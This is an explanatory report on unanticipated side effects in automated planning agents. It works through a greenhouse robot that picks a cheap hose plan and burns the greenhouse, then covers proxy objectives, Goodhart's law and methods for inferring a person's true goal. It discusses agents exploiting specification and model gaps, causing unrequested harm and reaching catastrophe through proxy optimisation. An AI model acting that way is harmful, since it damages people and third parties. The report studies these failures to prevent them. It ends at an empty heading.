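# Unanticipated side effects of planning agents and the gap between achieved and expected states

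## What a planning agent is and what counts as a side effect

A planning agent is a robot or computer program that works out a course of action before it acts. Given a goal, it searches a model of its surroundings for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Automated Planning and Acting*, describe this reasoning as asking what will result if the agent performs a certain action, and which actions it should perform to produce a desired effect. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in the *Introduction* to a later book, count web-based service agents as well as robots.

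A goal usually covers only a few features of the world, so an agent can reach it and still leave the world in a state that the person who set the goal neither expected nor wanted. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example in which a person asks a robot to water some greenhouse plants that sit under heat lamps. The person expects the robot to use a watering pail and doesn't know that it can use a nearby hose. The robot uses the hose because that gives the most efficient plan. Water hits the hot lamps, which shatter and drop sparks on the plants, and the greenhouse burns. The robot still achieved the goal it was given, because the plants were watered.

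*Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2026) uses "goal state divergence" to measure the difference between the state a robot reached and the state a person expected. The measure uses terms from classical planning.

### States and actions

Classical planning is a deliberately simple setting. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Classical Planning*, restrict it to environments that are fully observable, deterministic and static, with a single agent. The agent knows what state it is in, each action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. These assumptions are unrealistic for a greenhouse with people walking around in it, but they make side effects easier to study because the plan causes every difference between the world before it and the world after it.

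A fluent is a true-or-false statement about the world whose truth can change over time, such as "the plants are watered". A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment. Fluents outside the set are false, a convention planning researchers call the closed-world assumption. With $n$ fluents there are $2^n$ possible states, so ten fluents give 1,024.

An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects. The add effects are the fluents that the action makes true, and the delete effects are the fluents that it makes false. Poole and Mackworth, in *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, give the example of a delivery robot called Rob. Rob can pick up coffee only when he is at the coffee shop and has no coffee yet, and the only effect is that he then has coffee. He can deliver coffee only when he is in Sam's office and has coffee. Delivering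 it has two delete effects, so afterwards Rob has no coffee and Sam does not want any, whether or not he wanted some before.

In symbols, if the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, the next state is

$$T(s,a) = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

that is, take the current state, remove the delete effects and put in the add effects. If the preconditions do not hold, $T(s,a)$ is undefined and the agent cannot perform the action.

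Any fluent that appears in neither list keeps its value. This rule goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, the planner in the early robot Shakey. It keeps the effect lists short. Without them, even Rob's small world of 64 states and six actions would need a table giving the outcome of every possible action in every state. The rule also means that an action's two lists hold all of its consequences in the model. If water from a hose can start a fire but nobody has included fire in the hose action's effects, using the hose never starts a fire in the model.

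### Plans, costs and goals

A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the initial state and that ends in a state satisfying the goal. Each action has a cost, which might stand for time, energy or money, and the cost of a plan is the sum over its actions:

$$c(\pi) = \sum_{a_i \in \pi} c(a_i)$$

A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less. Several plans can tie for the lowest cost, so Sikes and colleagues refer to the set of optimal plans for a model. They write a model as a tuple $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{G} \rangle$. The domain $\mathcal{D}$ contains the fluents, actions and costs, $\mathcal{I}$ is the initial state, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the goal specification, which lists the few fluents that the person asks the agent to make true.

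The program that does the search is called a planner. It usually reads the model from two files written in a standard language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the actions and the kinds of fact that can hold, and the other describes the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Finding a best plan can be much harder than finding some plan. In the blocks world, one of Russell and Norvig's examples, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether any plan exists there, but deciding whether a plan of at most $k$ steps exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. An agent short of time may therefore act on a suboptimal plan, and the state it leaves behind will depend on which plan the search happened to find.

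States and goals are both sets of fluents, but *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) defines the initial state as a complete state and the goal as a partial one. A fluent missing from the initial state is false, whereas one missing from the goal may be true or false, and the plan counts as a solution either way. Russell and Norvig give the example of an agent whose goal is to be rich and famous. A state in which the agent is rich, famous and miserable satisfies that goal.

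If there are $n$ fluents and a goal fixes $k$ of them, $2^{n-k}$ final states satisfy the goal. Many of those states will be unreachable from the agent's starting state, so the count overstates the agent's options. But each extra fluent that the goal leaves out doubles the count, and people typically fix very few.

This kind of goal concerns only the final state. Poole and Mackworth call it an achievement goal and distinguish it from other kinds, such as the maintenance goal, which must hold in every state the agent passes through and often expresses a safety requirement. An achievement goal can still depend on earlier events. Sikes and colleagues point out that a modeller can add fluents that record what happened along the way, such as whether the robot ever entered a forbidden room, and these can be checked in the final state.

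### What counts as a side effect

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) informally defines a side effect as any change to the state that results from executing the plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The change is relative to the state before the agent acted. The paper also gives a formal version, the fluent side effect, for counting such changes one by one.

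This definition is broad. Suppose Rob's goal is for Sam to no longer want coffee. Rob gives Sam a cup and afterwards has no coffee. Having no coffee is a side effect, even though Rob can only satisfy Sam by giving the coffee away. Most side effects are probably this mundane.

The definition also depends on which fluents the model includes, since a change that no fluent describes cannot appear in the state. Klassen and colleagues suspect that classical planning research has largely overlooked the problem because people write planning domains by hand for specific tasks, and often leave out the symbols needed to represent many side effects. They expect the problem to become more pressing with general-purpose domain descriptions, perhaps learned from data, whose actions have many effects beyond those that matter for any one task.

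Klassen and colleagues conclude that whether a side effect is negative or positive depends on whom it affects. For example, if a robot has a screwdriver at the end of its plan, that may help the robot with later tasks, but it hinders everyone else in the house who needs the screwdriver.

A side effect is unanticipated if the person who set the goal did not expect it. In her master's thesis, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes (2025) uses "expectations" for what a person assumes about the robot's behaviour and about the state of the world once the robot has finished. Harm and surprise can occur separately, as the table shows.

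| | Harmful | Harmless or useful |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A robot truck drips oil wherever it drives, animals can no longer cross its path, and the operator knew about the leak | Rob has no coffee left after delivering it |
| Unexpected | The robot waters the plants with a hose and sets the greenhouse on fire | The robot waters the plants with the pail, as expected, but leaves the pail in an odd spot |

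The truck comes from an example by Klassen and colleagues, in which the oil keeps a beaver from reaching a tree and a raccoon from reaching a fountain. Their example does not include the operator who knows about the leak. The misplaced pail comes from Sikes, who uses it to illustrate the mildest kind of mismatch between what a robot did and what a person had in mind. Both distinctions are simpler than real cases, since a person may partly expect something, and a misplaced pail is no longer harmless if somebody trips over it.

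Research on safe planning has mostly focused on harmful side effects, while work on goal state divergence focuses on unexpected ones. The two overlap when an effect is both harmful and unexpected, as with the fire. Sikes assumes that a robot will avoid unwanted side effects if its final state closely matches what the person expected. This is plausible when people would have objected to any harm they foresaw. But the truck operator expects exactly what happens, and the truck still dirties the path. Matching the person's expectations also doesn't protect third parties whom nobody consulted.

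### The greenhouse as a planning problem

The greenhouse story is small enough to write out in full as a planning problem. Sikes and colleagues tell it in words, so the fluents and costs here are this report's own, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. There are seven fluents: watered, pail_available, hose_available, pail_used, hose_used, lamps_broken and fire. Two of them, pail_used and hose_used, are records of the kind just described, so the final state shows how the robot did the job. There are two actions.

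| Action | Cost | Precondition | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use the pail | 3 | pail_available | watered, pail_used | none |
| use the hose | 1 | hose_available | watered, hose_used, lamps_broken, fire | none |

The goal specification is a single fluent, watered. The hose action treats the whole chain of events, from splashed lamps to burning plants, as one step with a guaranteed outcome. A real hose would start a fire only sometimes, so a more realistic model would need probabilities, which classical planning does not have.

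There are two models of the situation. The agent model, which Sikes and colleagues call the robot model, consists of the initial state, actions and costs that the agent plans with. The human model is what the person believes those things to be. In the original story, the person doesn't know that the robot can use a hose at all. Here the person makes a simpler mistake. They are right about the actions and costs but believe that only the pail is available, when the hose is also available.

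| | Agent model | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | pail_available, hose_available | pail_available |
| Actions the robot can perform | use the pail, use the hose | use the pail |
| Cheapest plan | use the hose, cost 1 | use the pail, cost 3 |
| Final state | pail_available, hose_available, watered, hose_used, lamps_broken, fire | pail_available, watered, pail_used |

In the agent model, both preconditions hold at the start, so the robot can water the plants with the pail for 3, with the hose for 1, or with one after the other for 4. Using the hose alone is the optimal plan. Adding its effects to the initial state gives the achieved state, where the plan ends, and this state contains a fire.

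In the human model, hose_available is missing from the initial state and is therefore false, so the precondition of the hose action fails and the plants can only be watered with the pail. The pail plan has a cost of 3, which is the lowest possible as far as the person can tell. It ends in the expected state, in which the plants are watered, the lamps are intact and nothing burns.

The goal requires only watered, so both final states satisfy it. Seven fluents allow 128 states, and 64 of them satisfy the goal. The robot can reach one of these with the pail, one with the hose and one with both, and the greenhouse is on fire in two of the three. The person believes that the robot can reach only one state that satisfies the goal, and that state has no fire, so "water the plants" looks to the person like a complete instruction.

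The hose plan has three side effects under the informal definition: hose_used, lamps_broken and fire. The person expected none of them. The first does no damage by itself, and the other two belong in the table's cell for harmful, unexpected effects. All three are add effects of the hose action, so a planner that works with the agent model computes the fire correctly, in the same step that waters the plants, and still returns the hose plan.

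## Why the cheapest plan can do harm that the goal does not forbid

A planner that searches for an optimal plan compares plans only by whether the final state satisfies the goal and by what the plan costs. The greenhouse fire affects neither, so the robot chooses the lower-cost plan, which uses the hose. This can happen even when nobody is mistaken, because a person who knew all about the hose and still asked only for watered plants would get the same fire.

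### Indifference to what the goal leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a "tiny advantage". In a planning example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot sent to a location breaks a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path.

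The robot in the greenhouse uses the hose because doing so saves 2 units of cost, but it would have done the same for a saving of 0.01. The planner doesn't weigh the fire against the saving, because the model assigns no cost to the fire. A modeller could account for the fire by raising the cost of the hose action to 1,000, but only if the modeller had thought of the fire.

A planner that is indifferent to side effects does not prefer harmful ones, though. If the pail were the cheaper tool, the same one-word goal would be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, argues more generally that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. Amodei and colleagues do expect side effects to be harmful on average, since the existing state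 of the world may reflect people's preferences and a disruption moves away from it. That seems right for a tended greenhouse, but less obviously so for a neglected one.

Software that writes goals also omits intended effects. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) examines automatic translation of tasks into PDDL. In a five-step task for making an eggless chocolate cake, the translated goal marked every step as done but required only the last step's effect. A planner could reach that effect without producing the four intended intermediate effects. The same kind of omission affected 99.5% of the PDDL translations.

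*AM-Bench* (2026) tests what agents do when instructions are missing or ambiguous. When the constraints were missing or ambiguous, agents completed only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions, but their compliance fell by 73.0 points. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, completion fell by 57.2 points, most runs stayed compliant, and in some runs agents paused to ask for information. Some loss of compliance is unsurprising when the constraints aren't stated clearly. The small drop in completion matters more in practice, because a person who checks only whether the task was done will usually see nothing wrong.

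### When an incomplete objective becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an omission from the goal can cause. In its model, a state is a list of $L$ attributes, numbers that each measure something a person values. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Once the robot reaches this limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.

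The robot receives a proxy for the person's utility that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. It then changes the world gradually, pushing the proxy towards its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not have settled. They add that this need not be bad, since the lower bound may be tolerable.

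Suppose the true utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, with $x + y = 10$, and the proxy counts only $x$.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Moving $x$ from 2 to 5 helps the person. By $x = 8$ the gain is gone, and as $x$ nears 10 the true utility falls without limit. The proxy rises all the way, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. (The logarithm is undefined at zero, whereas the theorem assumes a utility defined everywhere, so the example illustrates the mechanism and isn't a strict instance.)

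The main theorem concerns the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least some level $u$ to the person:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Then for any $u$, any incomplete proxy that increases with each of its attributes, and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that if $b_k < B$, optimising the proxy eventually lowers true utility to $u$ or below. Since $u$ can be any number, the potential loss has no limit. If the set is not compact for some $u$, this guarantee fails.

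Compactness means, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. To see why this matters, replace the utility in the example with $x + y$ and let $y$ go below zero. The person is now equally happy with every split of the 10 units. The robot can raise $x$ and lower $y$ forever without doing any damage, and the set of good states stretches to infinity. Logarithms behave differently because each extra unit of $x$ is worth less than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this with the "sensitivity" of an attribute:

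$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the example, the sensitivities are $1/x$ for $x$ and $1/y$ for $y$. They start at 1/2 and 1/8, so moving resources from $y$ to $x$ raises utility until the sensitivities are equal at $x = 5$. Moving more resources after that lowers utility. The set is compact if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of one term per attribute, the slope of $C$ in each attribute stays above some positive number, and each sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as its attribute grows.

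The lower bound on $y$ matters just as much, because an agent that cannot push an omitted feature very far does limited harm by ignoring it. If $y$ cannot fall below 3, the robot ends at $x = 7$ with a true utility of 3.04, which is better than at the start, but if $y$ can fall to 1, the true utility is 2.20, which is worse than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy covers only the first two, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Optimizing any other pair also ends in a loss.

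The theorem doesn't transfer directly to classical planning. A planning goal is either satisfied or not, so once the plants are watered, the robot gains nothing by watering them more. With finitely many states, there is also a worst one, so the loss is bounded. The greenhouse fire is a by-product of a low-cost action, not a way to free up resources. In both settings the agent is indifferent to what its objective leaves out, but the "arbitrarily costly" part of the result applies only to agents that maximise something without end.

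Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the person revise the proxy as the robot works. In the example, the person could stop the robot at $x = 5$. They prove that a proxy built from the attributes with the highest sensitivities improves true utility near the current state, provided the robot wastes no resources. The person must also be able to react before the robot has changed the world too much. If the robot may waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. Revising the proxy would not have prevented the greenhouse fire, because a single action both waters the plants and starts the fire.

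Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the true goal as $G = M + \xi$, where $M$ is the proxy and $\xi$ the discrepancy. As an agent increases $M$, in some cases the proxy stays informative and $G$ approaches its maximum, but in the strong case $G$ goes to its minimum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how heavy the tail of $\xi$ is, meaning how readily the discrepancy takes extreme values. As this tail gets heavier relative to that of the goal, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. A proxy that is accurate for most plans can therefore fail badly under a thorough search, because the search tends to select the plans for which the proxy is inaccurate.

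### Effects missing from the agent's own model

So far the robot's model has been correct. If the modeller leaves fire out of the hose action's effects, the planner cannot foresee the fire, and the real greenhouse still burns. Extending the goal to "watered, and no fire" would have fixed the original problem, but it does not help here, because the hose plan satisfies the longer goal in the robot's model and is still the cheapest.

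*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) applies the same distinction, between gaps in the requirements and gaps in the model of the environment, to agents that write software. It argues that an agent's systematic search exploits both kinds of gap, even without deception or intent to evade evaluation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) covers both kinds with one theorem. It compares two ways of valuing policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The two valuations might differ because one uses the wrong reward or the wrong model of the world. If both are nontrivial, they are not equivalent, and the available policies include an open region of policy space, then the valuations rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The result is limited because an agent may never have to choose between those two policies, and because a finite list of plans,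 like the three in the greenhouse, contains no open region.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, collect cases from deployed systems. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls standing in the street because the cars' model did not include the fact that they could edge forward and startle the birds. The fault was in the model, since the objective of not hitting obstacles matched what users wanted.

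The third case from Saisubramanian and colleagues, which is harder to classify, is a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed, which is optimal for travel time, and splashes pedestrians. They attribute this to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not account for how undesirable splashing is. A better objective would help if the model represents the splash but assigns it no penalty, but not if the model leaves out the splash entirely, because the objective could not then penalize it.

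They give three reasons why an agent may lack the relevant knowledge. Side effects are hard to identify in advance, the system may be deployed in a different setting from those where developers trained and tested it, and people's preferences are hard to encode and vary between individuals and cultures. They also classify negative side effects by seven properties, which the greenhouse fire can illustrate.

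| Property | Possible values | The greenhouse fire |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | Safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable, by using the pail |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Common where robots use hoses near heat lamps |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Deterministic in the model, probabilistic in a real greenhouse |
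| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Unobserved if the robot has no fluent for fire and no sensor for it |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Does not prevent it, since the plants get watered |

Whether a side effect goes unnoticed depends most on its exclusivity, meaning whether it stops the agent from finishing its task. Effects that do so are relatively easy to identify, while those that leave the task intact are typically hard to identify at design time. Even when an effect is observable, the agent may have no information that it is undesirable, as when a robot detects a scratch it has made on a wall.

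Some models are incomplete on purpose. When an action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities, planning with all of them can be slow, so planners often use a reduced model that keeps only some, such as the most likely one. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement that slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. In a reduced model that leaves out sliding, the two speeds appear equally safe. If the robot does slide, it has no action prepared and must stop in the street to replan.

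They count replanning in an unsafe place as the negative side effect. For a reduced model $M'$, the affected states are

$$NSE(M') = \{s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0,\ D(s') \text{ is true},\ s' \notin \theta'(s,a)\}$$

These are states that an action can actually lead to, that a person has marked as risky ($D$), and that are missing from the outcomes $\theta'$ kept in the reduced model. Adding detail to the risky states doesn't help, because by then the robot is already in the street. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein instead use the full model for actions in states likely to lead to a risky one, and a single outcome per action everywhere else. In tests on electric-vehicle charging, a racetrack and sailing, they report that this significantly reduced side effects without affecting running time. But a person still had to describe the risky states in advance.

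### Listing what must not happen

The obvious remedy for both problems is to tell the agent what it must not do. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed this for classical planning, inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

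They introduce two kinds of condition. Let $s_0$ be the state when the person gives the command and $s_j$ the state after the $j$-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb($\psi$) if

$$\psi \text{ holds in } s_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \psi \text{ holds in } s_j \text{ for every } j$$

The weaker condition restore($\psi$) constrains only the final state. If $\psi$ held at the start, it must hold again at the end unless the goal requires it to be false. The goal overrides restore conditions because Weld and Etzioni think that a direct order should take priority over tidiness. Dont-disturb conditions, however, override the goal, so the agent refuses a task that it cannot do safely. Neither condition requires the agent to repair what was wrong before it started.

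Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb condition. Suppose a condition requires that every file either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting a paper that has no copy. It can copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free up space. Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the effects times the size of the condition, though the restrictions can make the whole search shorter or longer.

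In the original greenhouse, where the model includes the fire, "dont-disturb: no fire" is enough. The planner rejects the hose and waters the plants with the pail at a cost of 3. The restore version can fail because Weld and Etzioni's method plans for the goal first, without considering tidiness, and adds cleaning up afterwards. If the first phase picks the hose, the second looks for an action that puts out the fire, finds none and gives up on that clean-up goal, even though the pail would have met the condition from the start. Weld and Etzioni point out this weakness and say that it did not arise in the software cases they studied, where most actions have an inverse.

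*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses a single formula $\varphi$ that must be false in every state along the plan, including the first. If something is already burning when the robot receives its command, "avoid fire" therefore rules out every plan, whereas dont-disturb would let the robot carry on. The simplest method discards each state in which $\varphi$ is true when the search reaches it. The search can still find a compliant plan whenever one exists, and an optimal search can find a cheapest one.

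Steinmetz and colleagues add methods that recognise when a state will inevitably lead to $\varphi$ later. When the task was to find any compliant plan, discarding alone solved 271 of 573 test problems, and the best of the new methods solved 279. The new methods helped more with proving that no compliant plan exists, which an agent needs to do when deciding whether to refuse a task. Of 290 problems with no compliant plan, discarding alone proved this for 83 and the best method for 139.

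If the model is right, no plan that the planner returns will violate a listed condition. Weld and Etzioni assume that the planner has complete and correct information about the initial state, and that the action descriptions include every change. If fire isn't listed among the hose action's effects, a ban on fire won't rule out the hose plan.

Even with a correct model, a planner can cause harms that nobody listed. Suppose the robot can also let in the rain by opening the greenhouse roof, at a cost of 2, but this leaves the seedlings to freeze. Listing fire as a harm rules out the hose, so the cheapest remaining plan is to open the roof. Banning one harm makes the planner choose the next cheapest plan, which may cause another. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every kind of "vase" in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments,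 calls instead for a general heuristic against side effects. One common approach penalises any change, whether or not it is harmful.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much a designer would have to specify. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about, as an ordinary planning goal does. The designer's true preferences are $r^*$, and the agent maximises a proxy $\hat r$ with full knowledge of its environment. If the designer describes the preferences in a message of $k$ bits, then

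$$k \ge \mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r)$$

where the right-hand side, the mutual information, measures how much the proxy reveals about the true preferences. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless this quantity is impractically large. A list of forbidden outcomes adds bits to the message, but by this result no list of practical length would be enough.

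Those conditions limit where the result applies. The paper considers scenarios in which an agent that acts in ignorance is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, while a very competent agent with an arbitrary objective does far worse. That describes a hypothetical superintelligent system much better than a greenhouse robot with two actions. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Its theorem covers objectives that score outcomes, not rules that judge actions directly, such as "never use the hose". But a person who believes that the robot has only a pail has no reason to write that rule.

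## How mistaken beliefs about the agent lead people to give the wrong goal

To choose a goal for an agent, a person has to imagine what the agent will do with it, and they change the goal if they don't like the result. They use the human model to imagine this, but the agent plans with the agent model, so a goal can look right to the person and still lead to something they would have rejected. For example, "water the plants" looked complete to the person because they knew only about the pail.

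Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that research on badly specified objectives has mostly overlooked people's mistaken beliefs about the agent and concentrated on how hard it is to write a reward function. They claim that people's inability to model the robot correctly "lies at the heart of all value alignment problems". This is partly true by definition, because if failing to think something through counts as modelling the robot incorrectly, almost anyone who gets an unwelcome surprise has done so.

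### Three gaps between person and agent

Mechergui and Sreedharan use three differences between people and agents identified in earlier work on explanation: knowledge of the task, ability to draw inferences, and vocabulary. In that earlier work, the agent explains itself to try to correct the person's beliefs. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead use those beliefs, without trying to change them, to work out what the person was hoping for.

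*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a gap in knowledge. A tourist asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. The agent plans a metro journey, so the tourist arrives at the museum without seeing the river or the centre.

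People can fail to infer a side effect even when they have all the facts. Someone might know that the robot can use the hose, that hoses splash and that hot lamps shatter when wet, and still not connect these facts before asking the robot to water the plants. The robot's planner does connect them, but it gives the fire no weight when choosing a plan.

A robot might understand the vocabulary of an instruction differently from the person who gives it, and Tulli and colleagues mention "bake a pork" as an example. Suppose the robot's fluent for baked pork becomes true after an hour in the oven, while the person means meat that is cooked through. The robot can then satisfy its version of the goal and serve raw pork. *Goal Alignment* does not address this gap because it assumes that the person and the robot share the same fluents, but it says that existing methods could relax the assumption.

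### When a goal is misaligned

Write $\mathcal{G}^H$ for the goal that the person states and $\mathcal{G}^*$ for everything they actually want. Let $T^R(\pi)$ be the state in which an action sequence $\pi$ ends in the agent model, and $T^H(\pi)$ the state in which it ends in the human model. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the stated goal misaligned if there is some $\pi$ such that

$$T^R(\pi) \supseteq \mathcal{G}^H \quad \text{but} \quad T^R(\pi) \not\supseteq \mathcal{G}^*$$

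The robot could do what the person said without doing what they wanted. In the greenhouse, $\mathcal{G}^H$ contains only watered, and $\mathcal{G}^*$ contains watered and no_fire. The extra fluent no_fire is necessary because a goal here can only list fluents that should be true. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest adding such opposites to the model and always keeping each one at the reverse value of the original.

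The definition is easy to meet because it requires only that a bad action sequence exists, whether or not the robot would choose it. Even if the robot's optimal plan used the pail instead of the hose, "water the plants" would still be misaligned. By this standard, most everyday instructions are probably misaligned. The formula also doesn't include the human model, so a person who knows everything about the robot but forgets to mention fire has also given a misaligned goal. False beliefs often explain why $\mathcal{G}^H$ differs from $\mathcal{G}^*$.

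### A cup of tea

In the main example of *Goal Alignment*, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The optimal plan uses the nearest leaves, poor ones left at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The person hoped for good tea but either forgot to say so or didn't realise that the robot might use bad leaves.

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking the person "Are you sure that is all you need?" is bound to fail, because they will consult the same beliefs that produced the incomplete goal. Someone asking for tea doesn't add that it should contain water, since they can't imagine tea made without it. But they can easily answer "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" People can often recognise what they want when someone describes it, even if they couldn't have listed it themselves.

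Suppose the person also offers a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, puts it next to the cupboard, climbs it, takes the good leaves and makes the tea. Unknown to the person, the robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan. It may not be able to reach the expected state either. If the model has a fluent that records whether the robot has used the ladder, that fluent is true in the expected state, but the robot can't make it true. The person almost certainly doesn't care about the ladder, but the robot has to find that out.

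### Recovering the goal from the person's plan

The plan is still useful evidence, because the person believes it would give them what they want. If $\pi^H$ is the person's plan, the true goal must lie between the stated goal and the expected state:

$$\mathcal{G}^H \subseteq \mathcal{G}^* \subseteq T^H(\pi^H)$$

If the expected state contains $m$ fluents beyond the stated goal, there are $2^m$ candidates for the true goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan give a method for narrowing them down.

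1. The robot checks that it can achieve the stated goal at all, and stops if it can't.
2. It simulates the person's plan in the human model to obtain the expected state.
3. It looks for a plan of its own that achieves every fluent in that state. If it finds one, it acts without asking anything, since the true goal is somewhere among those fluents.
4. Otherwise it asks about the extra fluents one at a time. If the person cares about a fluent, the robot adds it to the goal, and it gives up if the extended goal is impossible.
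5. If the person doesn't care about a fluent, the robot drops it and checks whether it can now achieve everything else together, including fluents it hasn't asked about. If so, it stops asking and acts.

The order of the questions depends partly on how well each fluent explains the effort in the person's plan. Let $C(\pi^H)$ be the cost of that plan, and $C(\hat\pi^*_f)$ the cost of the cheapest plan in the human model that achieves the stated goal together with fluent $f$. Then

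$$p(f \in \mathcal{G}^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat\pi^*_f)|}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person chooses efficient plans. In the tea example, let every action cost 1 and set $\beta = 1$. The person's plan has five actions, but two would be enough if they wanted only tea: fetch the nearest leaves and make it.

| Fluent added to "tea made" | Cheapest plan in the human model | Relative weight |
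|---|---|---|
| Made with water | 2 actions | $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ |
| Ladder next to the cupboard | 4 actions | $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ |
| Good leaves | 5 actions | 1 |
| Robot used the ladder | 5 actions | 1 |

The action counts are illustrative, but Mechergui and Sreedharan also find that good leaves and ladder use get the highest weights. The two tie because the plan's length doesn't indicate whether the person wanted the leaves or wanted the robot up a ladder. Water gets a low weight, although the person certainly wants it, because including it takes no extra effort. The low weight does no harm as long as the robot can still make the tea with water, since the method keeps every fluent the person hasn't been asked about.

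The robot also considers how useful an answer would be. The value of asking about $f$ is

$$V_Q(f) = p(f \in \mathcal{G}^*)\,V(f \in \mathcal{G}^*) + \bigl(1 - p(f \in \mathcal{G}^*)\bigr)\,V(f \notin \mathcal{G}^*)$$

where each $V$ is the chance that the answer would settle whether the robot can achieve the true goal. A "yes" about something the robot cannot do settles the matter immediately. Computing $V$ exactly would mean testing every candidate goal, so the method uses a cheaper estimate. In the tea example one well-chosen question is enough, namely whether the person cares about the ladder. Over ten runs the algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than 8.

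The greenhouse example shows why the opposites of fluents matter. If the person plans to use the pail, the expected state contains pail_available, watered and pail_used. The robot can achieve all three with the pail, so it asks nothing and there is no fire. But only the record pail_used rules out the hose. Without it, the hose plan would achieve the rest of the expected state at a cost of 1, and the robot would burn the greenhouse down without asking. Adding an opposite for every fluent prevents this by putting no_fire into the expected state. It also adds "no hose available", the person's false belief. The robot can't make that true, so it has to ask whether the person minds there being a hose.

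### How hard the problem is, and how many questions it takes

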